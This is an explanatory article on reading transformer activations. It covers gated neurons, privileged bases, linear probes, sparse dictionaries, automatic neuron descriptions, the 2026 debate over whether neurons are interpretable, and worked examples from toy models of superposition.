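# Reading language model activations with probes and sparse feature dictionaries instead of single neurons

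## Neurons, directions and features in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. These carry whatever information about the text the prediction draws on, which might include what language it is in or whether the subject of the sentence was singular. Interpretability researchers try to recover that information from the activations. The simplest method is to take one number (one "neuron") at a time and look for the sort of text that makes it large. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to two other methods. Linear probes are small classifiers that test the activations for a concept someone has named in advance. Sparse dictionaries learn a large set of candidate units, sometimes millions, without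 labels.

For some years, most researchers considered single neurons poor units for interpreting language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as a neuron and where in the model neurons are found.

### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather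 than replacing it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. For one token, with $r^{(i)}$ for the stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ for the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ for the MLP output,

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

and $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding. After the last layer one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the prediction.

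Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that layer 3 adds is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds its negative. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and about as many neurons in later layers read from it.

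### One gated neuron

In older transformers, a neuron took the dot product of the stream with one vector of input weights and applied a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Most current models use a gated version, most commonly SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma uses a similar version, GeGLU.

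Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write out a single such neuron. It has three weight vectors, all as long as the residual stream: gate weights, input weights and output weights. Let $x$ be the stream just before the MLP layer, after a rescaling step called layer normalization. Then

$$x_{\text{gate}} = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad x_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \times x_{\text{in}},$$

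where $\text{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The single number $a$ is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds $a \, w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. Training fixes $w_{\text{out}}$, so in use the text affects only how much of that vector goes in, and with which sign.

Swish leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If $x_{\text{gate}} = 3$ and $x_{\text{in}} = 2$, the activation is about 5.7. If $x_{\text{in}}$ is $-2$ instead, the activation is about $-5.7$, so the neuron subtracts the vector it added before. If $x_{\text{gate}} = -3$ and $x_{\text{in}} = 2$, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about $-0.28$.

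So a gated neuron can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and a description of the texts that make it most positive leaves out what it does when it is negative. Which sign counts as positive is a convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips the sign of every activation but doesn't change the neuron's effect on the model. They give the example of a neuron whose gate weights detect "the next token should be a verb" and whose input and output weights both lie along a direction for the token *review*. When the model's state favours a verb, this neuron strengthens the state's existing leaning towards or away from *review*, and otherwise it does very little.

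Stacking all the neurons of a layer into matrices gives the usual formula, here in the notation of *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025):

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\big(f(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, $f$ is Swish, and $h$ is the vector called $x$ above. Each row of $W_{\text{up}}$ holds one neuron's input weights, and each column of $W_{\text{down}}$ is one neuron's output vector. The neurons' activations are the inputs to $W_{\text{down}}$, and *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) takes them at the same point. The output of $W_{\text{down}}$ is a vector of the residual stream's length, and each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. People have sometimes treated these output entries as "neurons" too, and Arora and colleagues object that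 earlier comparisons between neurons and learned dictionaries did so.

### Privileged and unprivileged coordinates

The objection depends on the fact that MLP activations have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. Elhage and colleagues use this term when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with the individual coordinates.

The residual stream has no privileged basis because we can rotate it without changing the model's predictions. For any rotation $R$, we can adjust every matrix that adds to the stream so that its output is rotated by $R$, and every matrix that takes input from the stream so that it undoes $R$ first. Each layer then works with the same numbers as before, although the stream's coordinates have changed. (Layer normalization complicates this slightly, but researchers can fold most of it into the neighbouring matrices.) Two models can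 therefore compute the same function with entirely different seventeenth coordinates, so the architecture gives us no reason to expect that coordinate to have a meaning of its own.

The same trick fails inside the MLP layer because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU maps $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. Rotating $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The rotation therefore changes what the layer computes. Swish and the elementwise product in a gated layer break the symmetry in the same way.

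The rotation argument concerns what the architecture favours, but training has its own effects. Large transformers develop a few residual stream coordinates with values up to 20 times those of any other, which the argument gives no reason to expect. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They trained versions with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the unusually large values disappeared from the stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute the effect to the optimizer, Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours the coordinates in which the weights are expressed. The stream's coordinates are therefore not perfectly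 arbitrary in practice, though the model does not need them to be special.

A privileged basis does not guarantee interpretable neurons. It makes training more likely to put one feature on one neuron, but other pressures may outweigh this effect. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported only limited success in finding MLP neurons they could interpret.

### Concepts, features and the linear representation hypothesis

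Here, a concept is a property of the text that people can name, such as "is in French". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses a stricter test, under which a concept must be something one can vary in isolation, as when "king" becomes "queen" and the language stays English. A feature is a supposed unit of the model's representation, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Concepts and features may not match, but many papers use "feature" for both.

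A direction is a vector in activation space, and reading along it means taking its dot product with the activation. Reading one neuron is the special case where the direction has a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere.

The linear representation hypothesis connects features with directions. Its usual form dates from 2022, when Elhage and others at Anthropic proposed that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. As a formula,

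$$h = b + x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ a constant offset, $W_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ how strongly that feature is present. Chris Olah, one of the originators, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had combined two claims. The first is that each feature occupies a single dimension. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that features present at the same time add up and a stronger feature is a longer vector. Olah thinks the second matters far more. If some features need two or three dimensions, most methods still work with small changes. If features do not add, even basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights, are open again.

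*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The survey considers the strong form refuted because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. It argues that the weak form can't be refuted, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature the hypothesis was never meant to cover. It recommends that each claim specify a model, a place in the model, a concept and a body of text, so that the claim can turn out false. That seems right, and it means that "concepts are linear in language models" is better read as a summary of many separate findings than as a law.

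### Two concepts in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The model represents concept A along $(0.8, 0.6)$ and concept B along the perpendicular direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$.

Someone who looks at the second coordinate alone sees 0.6 when A is present and 0.8 when B is. It responds to two unrelated things, and so looks polysemantic, to use the field's word (a unit that responds to one is monosemantic). Reading along A's direction instead gives

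$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 1$$

for A, and

$$(-0.6) \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$$

for B. The mixing has gone.

Reading along each concept's direction recovers its strength for any amounts of A and B. For example, when A has strength 2 and B has strength 3, the activation is $(-0.2, 3.6)$. The first coordinate is almost zero even though both concepts are strongly present, but reading along A's direction gives exactly 2, and reading along B's gives exactly 3.

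This example has as many dimensions as concepts, and a rotation alone can make every coordinate look mixed. Mixed coordinates therefore don't prove superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using slightly overlapping directions. Superposition would require at least a third concept in this plane. Mixed coordinates are expected in the residual stream, where the architecture favours no rotation over any other, but they need more explanation in MLP activations.

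### Ablation and steering

Reading leaves the model alone. To find out whether a unit matters, researchers change it while the model runs and watch the output.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over some body of text. Mean ablation is often the fairer test. If a neuron's activation is normally around 5, setting it to 0 may make the model perform worse because 0 is an unusual input, rather than because the model has lost information. Researchers can also ablate a direction by subtracting the activation's component along that direction.

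In the example above, zeroing the second coordinate of $(-0.2, 3.6)$ leaves $(-0.2, 0)$, which removes nearly all of both concepts. Removing A's direction instead leaves $(-1.8, 2.4)$, where the reading is still 3 for B but 0 for A.

Steering adds a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour, for example to turn English output into French. A common way to get the direction is to average the activations on texts with a concept and subtract the average on texts without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the basis of steering and lists ways real models depart from it: directions drift between layers or languages, and they are rarely exactly orthogonal.

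Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a direction for reading a concept and a direction for writing it are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In the first example they coincide because A and B are at right angles. If A instead lies along $(1, 0)$ and B along $(0.6, 0.8)$, reading along A's own direction gives 0.6 when only B is present. Reading with $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 for A and 0 for B. But adding that vector to strengthen A also lowers the amount of B by about 0.94, whereas adding $(1, 0)$ leaves B unchanged. A vector that detects a concept well can therefore be poor for steering, so a failure to steer with it is weak evidence that the concept was absent.

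### Three ways of reading, and the evidence for each

The simplest way to read an activation is to take one coordinate, usually a neuron in an MLP layer. This requires no training, and the neuron is certainly part of the model. A probe learns a direction from labelled examples, so it can find a concept spread over many neurons, but only if someone has labelled that concept. A sparse dictionary learns many directions at once without labels. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each activation from a few active entries, called latents. People then try to work out what each latent represents, but it may not match any feature of the model.

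Researchers often judge a neuron or a latent by the texts that activate it. Anthropic distinguishes specificity, which is how likely the concept is to be present when the unit fires, from sensitivity, which is how likely the unit is to fire when the concept is present. Examining the texts that activate a unit most strongly tests only its specificity. A unit that fires only on French text would pass this test even if it fired on just a tenth of all French text. Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on labelled text it was not trained on, and a dictionary by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

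None of these measures shows that the model uses a concept that can be read from its activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish formation from use, since a concept may be linearly decodable at some layer while nothing later in the model depends on it. Ablation and steering test for use, but a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. The result is therefore informative only if the effect is specific, meaning that the target concept changes in the output and unrelated concepts stay the same.

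## What neurons respond to, judged from the text that activates them

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text and record the neuron's activation at every token. They then look for what the passages with the highest activations, often the top ten or twenty, have in common. If all of them mention the *Titanic*, the working description is "mentions the *Titanic*". Researchers then need to check the description on passages they didn't use to form it. The neuron should fire where the description fits and not elsewhere.

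Ranking passages by how strongly they activate a neuron takes little work and needs no labelled examples. But the researcher has to decide how far down the list to read, and how different two passages must be before they count as examples of different things. Much of the disagreement over neurons comes from those two decisions.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example of a neuron that responds to several different things comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the model's neurons in *Zoom In* and came to think that most of them could be understood. One of their best examples was a family of neurons that respond to curves. The images that activated one of these neurons most strongly all contained curves at a particular angle, while images that activated it moderately contained rougher curves or curves at slightly the wrong angle.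 As the researchers rotated an image, the neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose.

They also used feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a neuron's activation. For these neurons it produced curves. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the method shows what causes a neuron to fire, which a list of top images alone cannot do. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They still acknowledged that the neurons might respond rarely or weakly to something else.

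Another InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these might share some subtle visual property, because feature visualization produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic and thought them a serious obstacle to tracing how a network computes. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually.

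*Zoom In* also describes a circuit that seemed to show how such neurons arise. One InceptionV1 neuron detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no equally pure car neuron. Instead, the car neuron connects strongly to several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was saving neurons by spreading "car" across ones that also represent other things, which they called superposition. This was a natural interpretation, but it rested on very few worked examples, all from one image model.

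### How the corpus changes the description

The choice of text causes a further problem in language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched several collections of text, including Wikipedia and a collection of books, for the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT, an early transformer from Google. A unit's top sentences within one collection often seemed to share a single simple concept, but its top sentences in another collection seemed just as coherent and shared a different concept.

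This is partly because any one collection of text covers only a narrow range of English sentences. Suppose a unit responds to dates, sports scores and recipe quantities. In a collection of match reports, its top twenty sentences will all contain scores, so a reader won't see that it also responds to dates and recipe quantities. Testing the description "sports scores" on new match reports wouldn't reveal the omission, because the description would pass.

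Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion when they examined combinations of units instead of single ones. People are evidently good at finding a theme in twenty sentences, however the sentences were chosen. So a coherent list is weak evidence that a unit has one meaning or that it is a better thing to study than an arbitrary direction. Anyone who claims that neurons are interpretable needs to make the same measurement on random directions for comparison.

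### Scoring descriptions automatically

Reading top passages by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, gave the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 307,200 of them. For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages with the activation marked at every token and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then received the description with other passages, this time without the activations, and estimated the activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the estimates $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

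$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are no better than noise.

Suppose a neuron has activations 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4 on the five tokens "the Titanic was a ship". Given the description "mentions the *Titanic*", a simulator might estimate 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the estimates and the actual activations is 0.875, although the estimates miss one of the two tokens on which the neuron fires. Correlation gives large values the most weight, so a description can score well while leaving out the weaker responses.

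Even by this forgiving standard, most descriptions scored badly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. These low scores can't establish that neurons are hopeless units of analysis, though many readers took them as further evidence of it. A score can be low because the neuron has no short description, but also because GPT-4 described a simple neuron poorly, or described it well and then simulated it poorly.

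Later work improved the descriptions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained small open models to write descriptions and to simulate neurons from them. For each neuron, they generated many candidate descriptions and kept the one that best predicted activations, treating positive and negative activations separately. They described all of the more than 450,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and these descriptions scored at least as well on automatic evaluation as those written by human experts. The results are only loosely comparable with those from 2023 because the neurons came from a different model, but the explainer model was probably responsible for some of the earlier failure.

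All these methods look for one description per side of a neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead sorts a neuron's activating passages into clusters, then has a language model write and refine a description of each cluster. For example, it separated one neuron's passages into a cluster about causes and another about uses of prepositions. A polysemantic neuron then gets a list of descriptions instead of a single bad one. The number of clusters matters a great deal, because with enough of them one could describe any set of passages, even a random one.

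### Recursive generalization

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread most of this evidence. Much of the evidence was his own, since he had co-written *Zoom In* and started the GPT-4 project at OpenAI. The essay drew far more attention than interpretability research usually does.

He reinterprets both of the early vision examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October about the essay, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors had rejected this kind of explanation. The methods of *Zoom In* can at least test it. If it is right, a plain V on an empty background should activate the neuron, and cats or cars drawn without the V should not. It would also have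 to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

Cammarata objects that if the network had stored "car" in the combination of dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it, and he found none that did. This is a stronger point than the V shape, because it concerns what the network does with the supposed hidden feature rather than what people see in a set of pictures. He considers the connections in the car circuit ordinary generalization and composition. He also writes that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

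Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements that have since become common, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. On the superposition account, a network with too few neurons should start to combine unrelated things in single neurons, but the neurons in his small versions responded to broader concepts instead. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger version had a neuron for each of several kinds. These results rest on his own judgements of what is easy to interpret, but they suggest that the original neurons were hard to interpret because of the model's architecture.

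He proposes that the remaining mixed neurons arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts during training to also respond to something related to what it already responds to, then to something related to that. In his example, a neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the trained neuron's top passages would see no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself" and would call the neuron polysemantic.

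If neurons group things arbitrarily, researchers can infer almost nothing from one thing a neuron responds to about the others, and they must first separate the mixture with a learned dictionary. They can study neurons directly if neurons build up their responses in steps, because there is then a reason for each grouping.

A chain of associations can connect almost any two topics. Someone who already expects a connection between "iy" and home repairs will find one, and could probably find one between cats and cars too. The "iy" case is persuasive because of the order in which the responses appeared during training, and Cammarata says that this pattern has held wherever he has followed neurons as they develop. Choosing neurons at random and writing down the predicted extensions before looking at the next stage of training would give much better evidence than selected examples.

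### The Qwen audit and what counts as one job

The essay's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately, so the model's roughly 1.6 million neurons have about 3.3 million poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

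He contrasts this with two results from 2023. The GPT-4 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and in a small one-layer model at Anthropic, a human rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14. Better tools surely account for some of the change. But 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, because the models differ and predicting a neuron's activation token by token is a harder test than judging that its passages belong together.

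The audit has no fixed definition of "one job", as Cammarata says in a footnote. The share of poles with one job depends on how weak an activation the analyst counts, how deep in the network the neuron is, and what the analyst regards as one thing. He mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which analysts could count as one job or two. Weak activations mostly add related material. His *Titanic* neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump.

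Two analysts can reach different conclusions about the same neuron from the same text if they use different activation thresholds. Suppose that over a million tokens a neuron's highest activation is 10, and that it exceeds 5 on 200 tokens, all about the *Titanic*. One analyst counts only activations above half the maximum, looks at those 200 tokens and records one topic. Another takes the top 1% of tokens, which is 10,000 of them. Nearly all have activations far below 5 and concern voyages, steam engines and other things the neuron weakly responds to, so this analyst may record several topics. Cammarata prefers not to use one threshold for every neuron, and thinks an analyst should take each neuron's own range of activations into account.

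Judging a neuron from text can also miss real connections. Some "unrelated jobs" of the *Titanic* neuron turned out to be places where the next word was "boat". The tool had used only the text before the token, so it missed the connection. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), a forum summary of the essay, describes the 2–4% as poles that looked like arbitrary mixtures, whereas the essay's main text calls them not yet understood. The summary's claim is stronger, because a pole nobody understands may be a mixture or may respond to one thing that nobody has recognised.

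Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), moves away from counting concepts for much the same reason. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues point out that whether a neuron looks monosemantic can depend on what the analyst considers a single concept, so they ask instead what job the neuron does in the model's computation. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. This position is more careful than the essay's title, and probably easier to defend.

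### Objections to the essay

MIT Technology Review collected objections from three researchers, which *Media Monitor* reports in paraphrase. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata largely agrees about its status, calling it a working hypothesis. Potts's second objection is more important, because even if every neuron had a good description, someone would still need to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that how much these combinations matter is an open question.

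Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thinks the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Cammarata's is about whether a neuron's responses have one main theme, while Hilton's is about how the model works. Someone could know the main theme of every neuron and still not understand how the model works. The public confusion that Hilton worries about comes from treating the first kind of understanding as the second, and Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far.

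Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability.

In a November forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results rest on and suggested repeating them on other kinds of text, including gibberish, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. As with BERT, descriptions drawn from ordinary text may be accurate on ordinary text but fail on the unusual inputs where people most need to know what a model is doing.

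Tests of the new descriptions call for similar caution. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge model given a neuron's description can distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For most neurons, random text makes this fairly easy. If a neuron responds only to the *Titanic*, the description "ships" is far too broad but would nearly always pass, because few random passages mention ships. Passages about other ships would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also run more demanding checks. In one, an AI agent uses the description to write text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is close to what feature visualization did for images.

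Nobody has yet published an outside check of the 90% figure. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply from inneratom-ai (2026), did not test the figure but measured how many neurons a model needs on each token. It also announced a labelling study to test the figure. Having several people independently label the same poles, with random directions mixed in, would provide better evidence than any argument about thresholds.

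### Weak activations and effects on the output

A list of top passages covers very little of what a neuron does. On most tokens the neuron's activation is small, and a description based on the top passages leaves those tokens out. A layer has a great many of these small activations, and they add up. Suppose that at some token ten neurons have activation 5 and 10,000 have activation 0.1, and that their output vectors all have length 1 and point in random directions. The ten strong contributions sum to a vector about 16 long, and the weak ones sum to a vector about 10 long. Reading passages can't show whether the model depends on the second vector. Goodfire's ablations suggest that it mostly doesn't, at least in the model they tested.

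The activating text also doesn't show what a neuron adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is active for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", but judged only by the text that activates it, it looks as polysemantic as a neuron that responds to cats and cars. The automatic description of when it activates, produced with the method of Choi and colleagues, does not mention John.

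The sign matters here too. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Someone who ignored the sign and looked up the tokens that the output vector promotes would miss "John" again.

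## Superposition as an explanation of mixed neurons

Olah and colleagues thought that some dog neurons in InceptionV1 also represented cars because the network had too few neurons. The superposition hypothesis generalizes this idea to any model that can benefit from many more features than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, training stores the features along overlapping directions, and a neuron looks mixed because several features contribute to its activation. If the hypothesis is right, no rotation of the activations will give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

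In 2022, no one had yet clearly demonstrated that a neural network could represent features in superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on invented data, so they knew every feature in advance and could look up its direction in the weights.

### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a hidden state $h$ of only $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

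$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction along which the network stores feature $i$, and the network reads the feature back along the same direction. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each output. Training minimizes

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands in for how much a real model's predictions would gain from feature $i$.

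Without the final ReLU, the network always stored the $m$ most important features in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. The full network did the same when every feature was always active, but it stored more than $m$ features when they were active less often. For example, with five features and two dimensions, it stored two features when all were always active. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

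Sparsity matters because of how the errors arise. Consider the inputs on which just one feature $i$ is active, at full strength. Their contribution to the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2 .$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, where only feature $i$ is present but output $j$ also responds because the two directions overlap. If the overlap $W_j \cdot W_i$ is negative, ReLU sets the false reading to zero, so the overlap causes no error. A negative bias similarly removes false readings from small positive overlaps, though it also lowers the true readings. Most of the remaining errors occur when several features are active together, which becomes rare as sparsity rises.

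### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the hidden state $h$ is a single number. The features have weights $+1$ and $-1$, so $h = x_1 - x_2$, and they are read back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

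If only the first feature is present, $h = 1$ and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, $h = -1$ and the outputs are 0 and 1. If neither is present, both outputs are 0. The code fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to $h = 0$ and both outputs are 0. This happens with probability $p^2$ and produces a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total error is $2p^2$.

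The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average, $p$, for the second. The expected error is then the second feature's variance, $p(1-p)$. Sharing is better when

$$2p^2 < p(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p < \tfrac13 .$$

At $p = 0.05$ the errors are 0.005 for sharing and 0.0475 for storing one feature, so sharing is nearly ten times better. At $p = 0.5$ they are 0.5 and 0.25, and sharing is twice as bad. (Shi and colleagues let the alternative network guess 0 instead of the average, which moves the threshold to $\tfrac12$. The toy model's bias allows it to guess the average, so $\tfrac13$ is the fairer comparison.)

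The gain depends entirely on the nonlinearity. The best linear estimate of either feature from $h$ explains exactly half of its variance, however rare the features are. The unexplained variance of the two features adds up to $p(1-p)$, the same total error as storing one feature and dropping the other. A linear classifier could therefore do badly on a feature that the hidden state encodes almost perfectly.

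### The phase change

In the two-feature network, Elhage and colleagues varied how often both features were active and the importance of the second feature, from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first. Depending on these settings, the trained network did not learn the second feature, represented both features in the same dimension, or used the dimension only for the second feature. The outcome changed abruptly as the settings varied.

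The binary example shows where such a boundary comes from. With importances $I_1$ and $I_2$, and $I_2$ the smaller, sharing costs $p^2(I_1+I_2)$ and dropping the second feature costs $I_2\,p(1-p)$. Sharing wins when

$$p < \frac{I_2}{I_1 + 2I_2}.$$

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is worthwhile only when the second feature is present less than one time in twelve, because every collision also damages the more important feature. At the boundary, the two solutions are equally good but have very different weights ($[1, 0]$ on one side and $[1, -1]$ on the other), so the best solution changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

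Shi and colleagues report an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for a version of the model without a bias. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be positive and about equal, so you can tell from the hidden number that a feature is present but not which one.

### Polygons

In larger toy models, features settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

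$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with no overlaps scores 1. Two features pointing in opposite directions score ½ each. Three at the corners of a triangle score ⅔ each, and five in a pentagon score ⅖. The measured values clustered at these fractions, and ½ was the most stable, persisting over a wide range of sparsity.

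The pentagon lets the network represent extra features, but the features interfere with one another. When one feature is active with strength 1, the readings for the two opposite features are $-0.81$, which ReLU sets to zero, but the readings for its two neighbours are $+0.31$. A bias of $-0.31$ would silence the neighbours but also reduce the active feature's reading to 0.69. The trained networks used a slight negative bias and compensated with longer vectors.

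When three features are arranged in a triangle, a decoder can recover a single active feature exactly. But if all three are equally active, they add up to zero, which is also the hidden state when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometric shapes were partly a quirk of their model, and later toy models support this. Shi and colleagues describe one with a different loss, which favours a single large block of overlapping features over small polygons, and others in which correlated features form clusters or rings. The finding that training can exploit sparsity at all is probably more general than the particular shapes.

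Which features overlap depends on which occur together. In the toy networks, features that tended to be active at the same time had perpendicular directions, and features that were never active together had opposite directions. If superposition explains mixed neurons, they should combine things that seldom appear in the same input, and cat faces and car fronts fit this prediction well.

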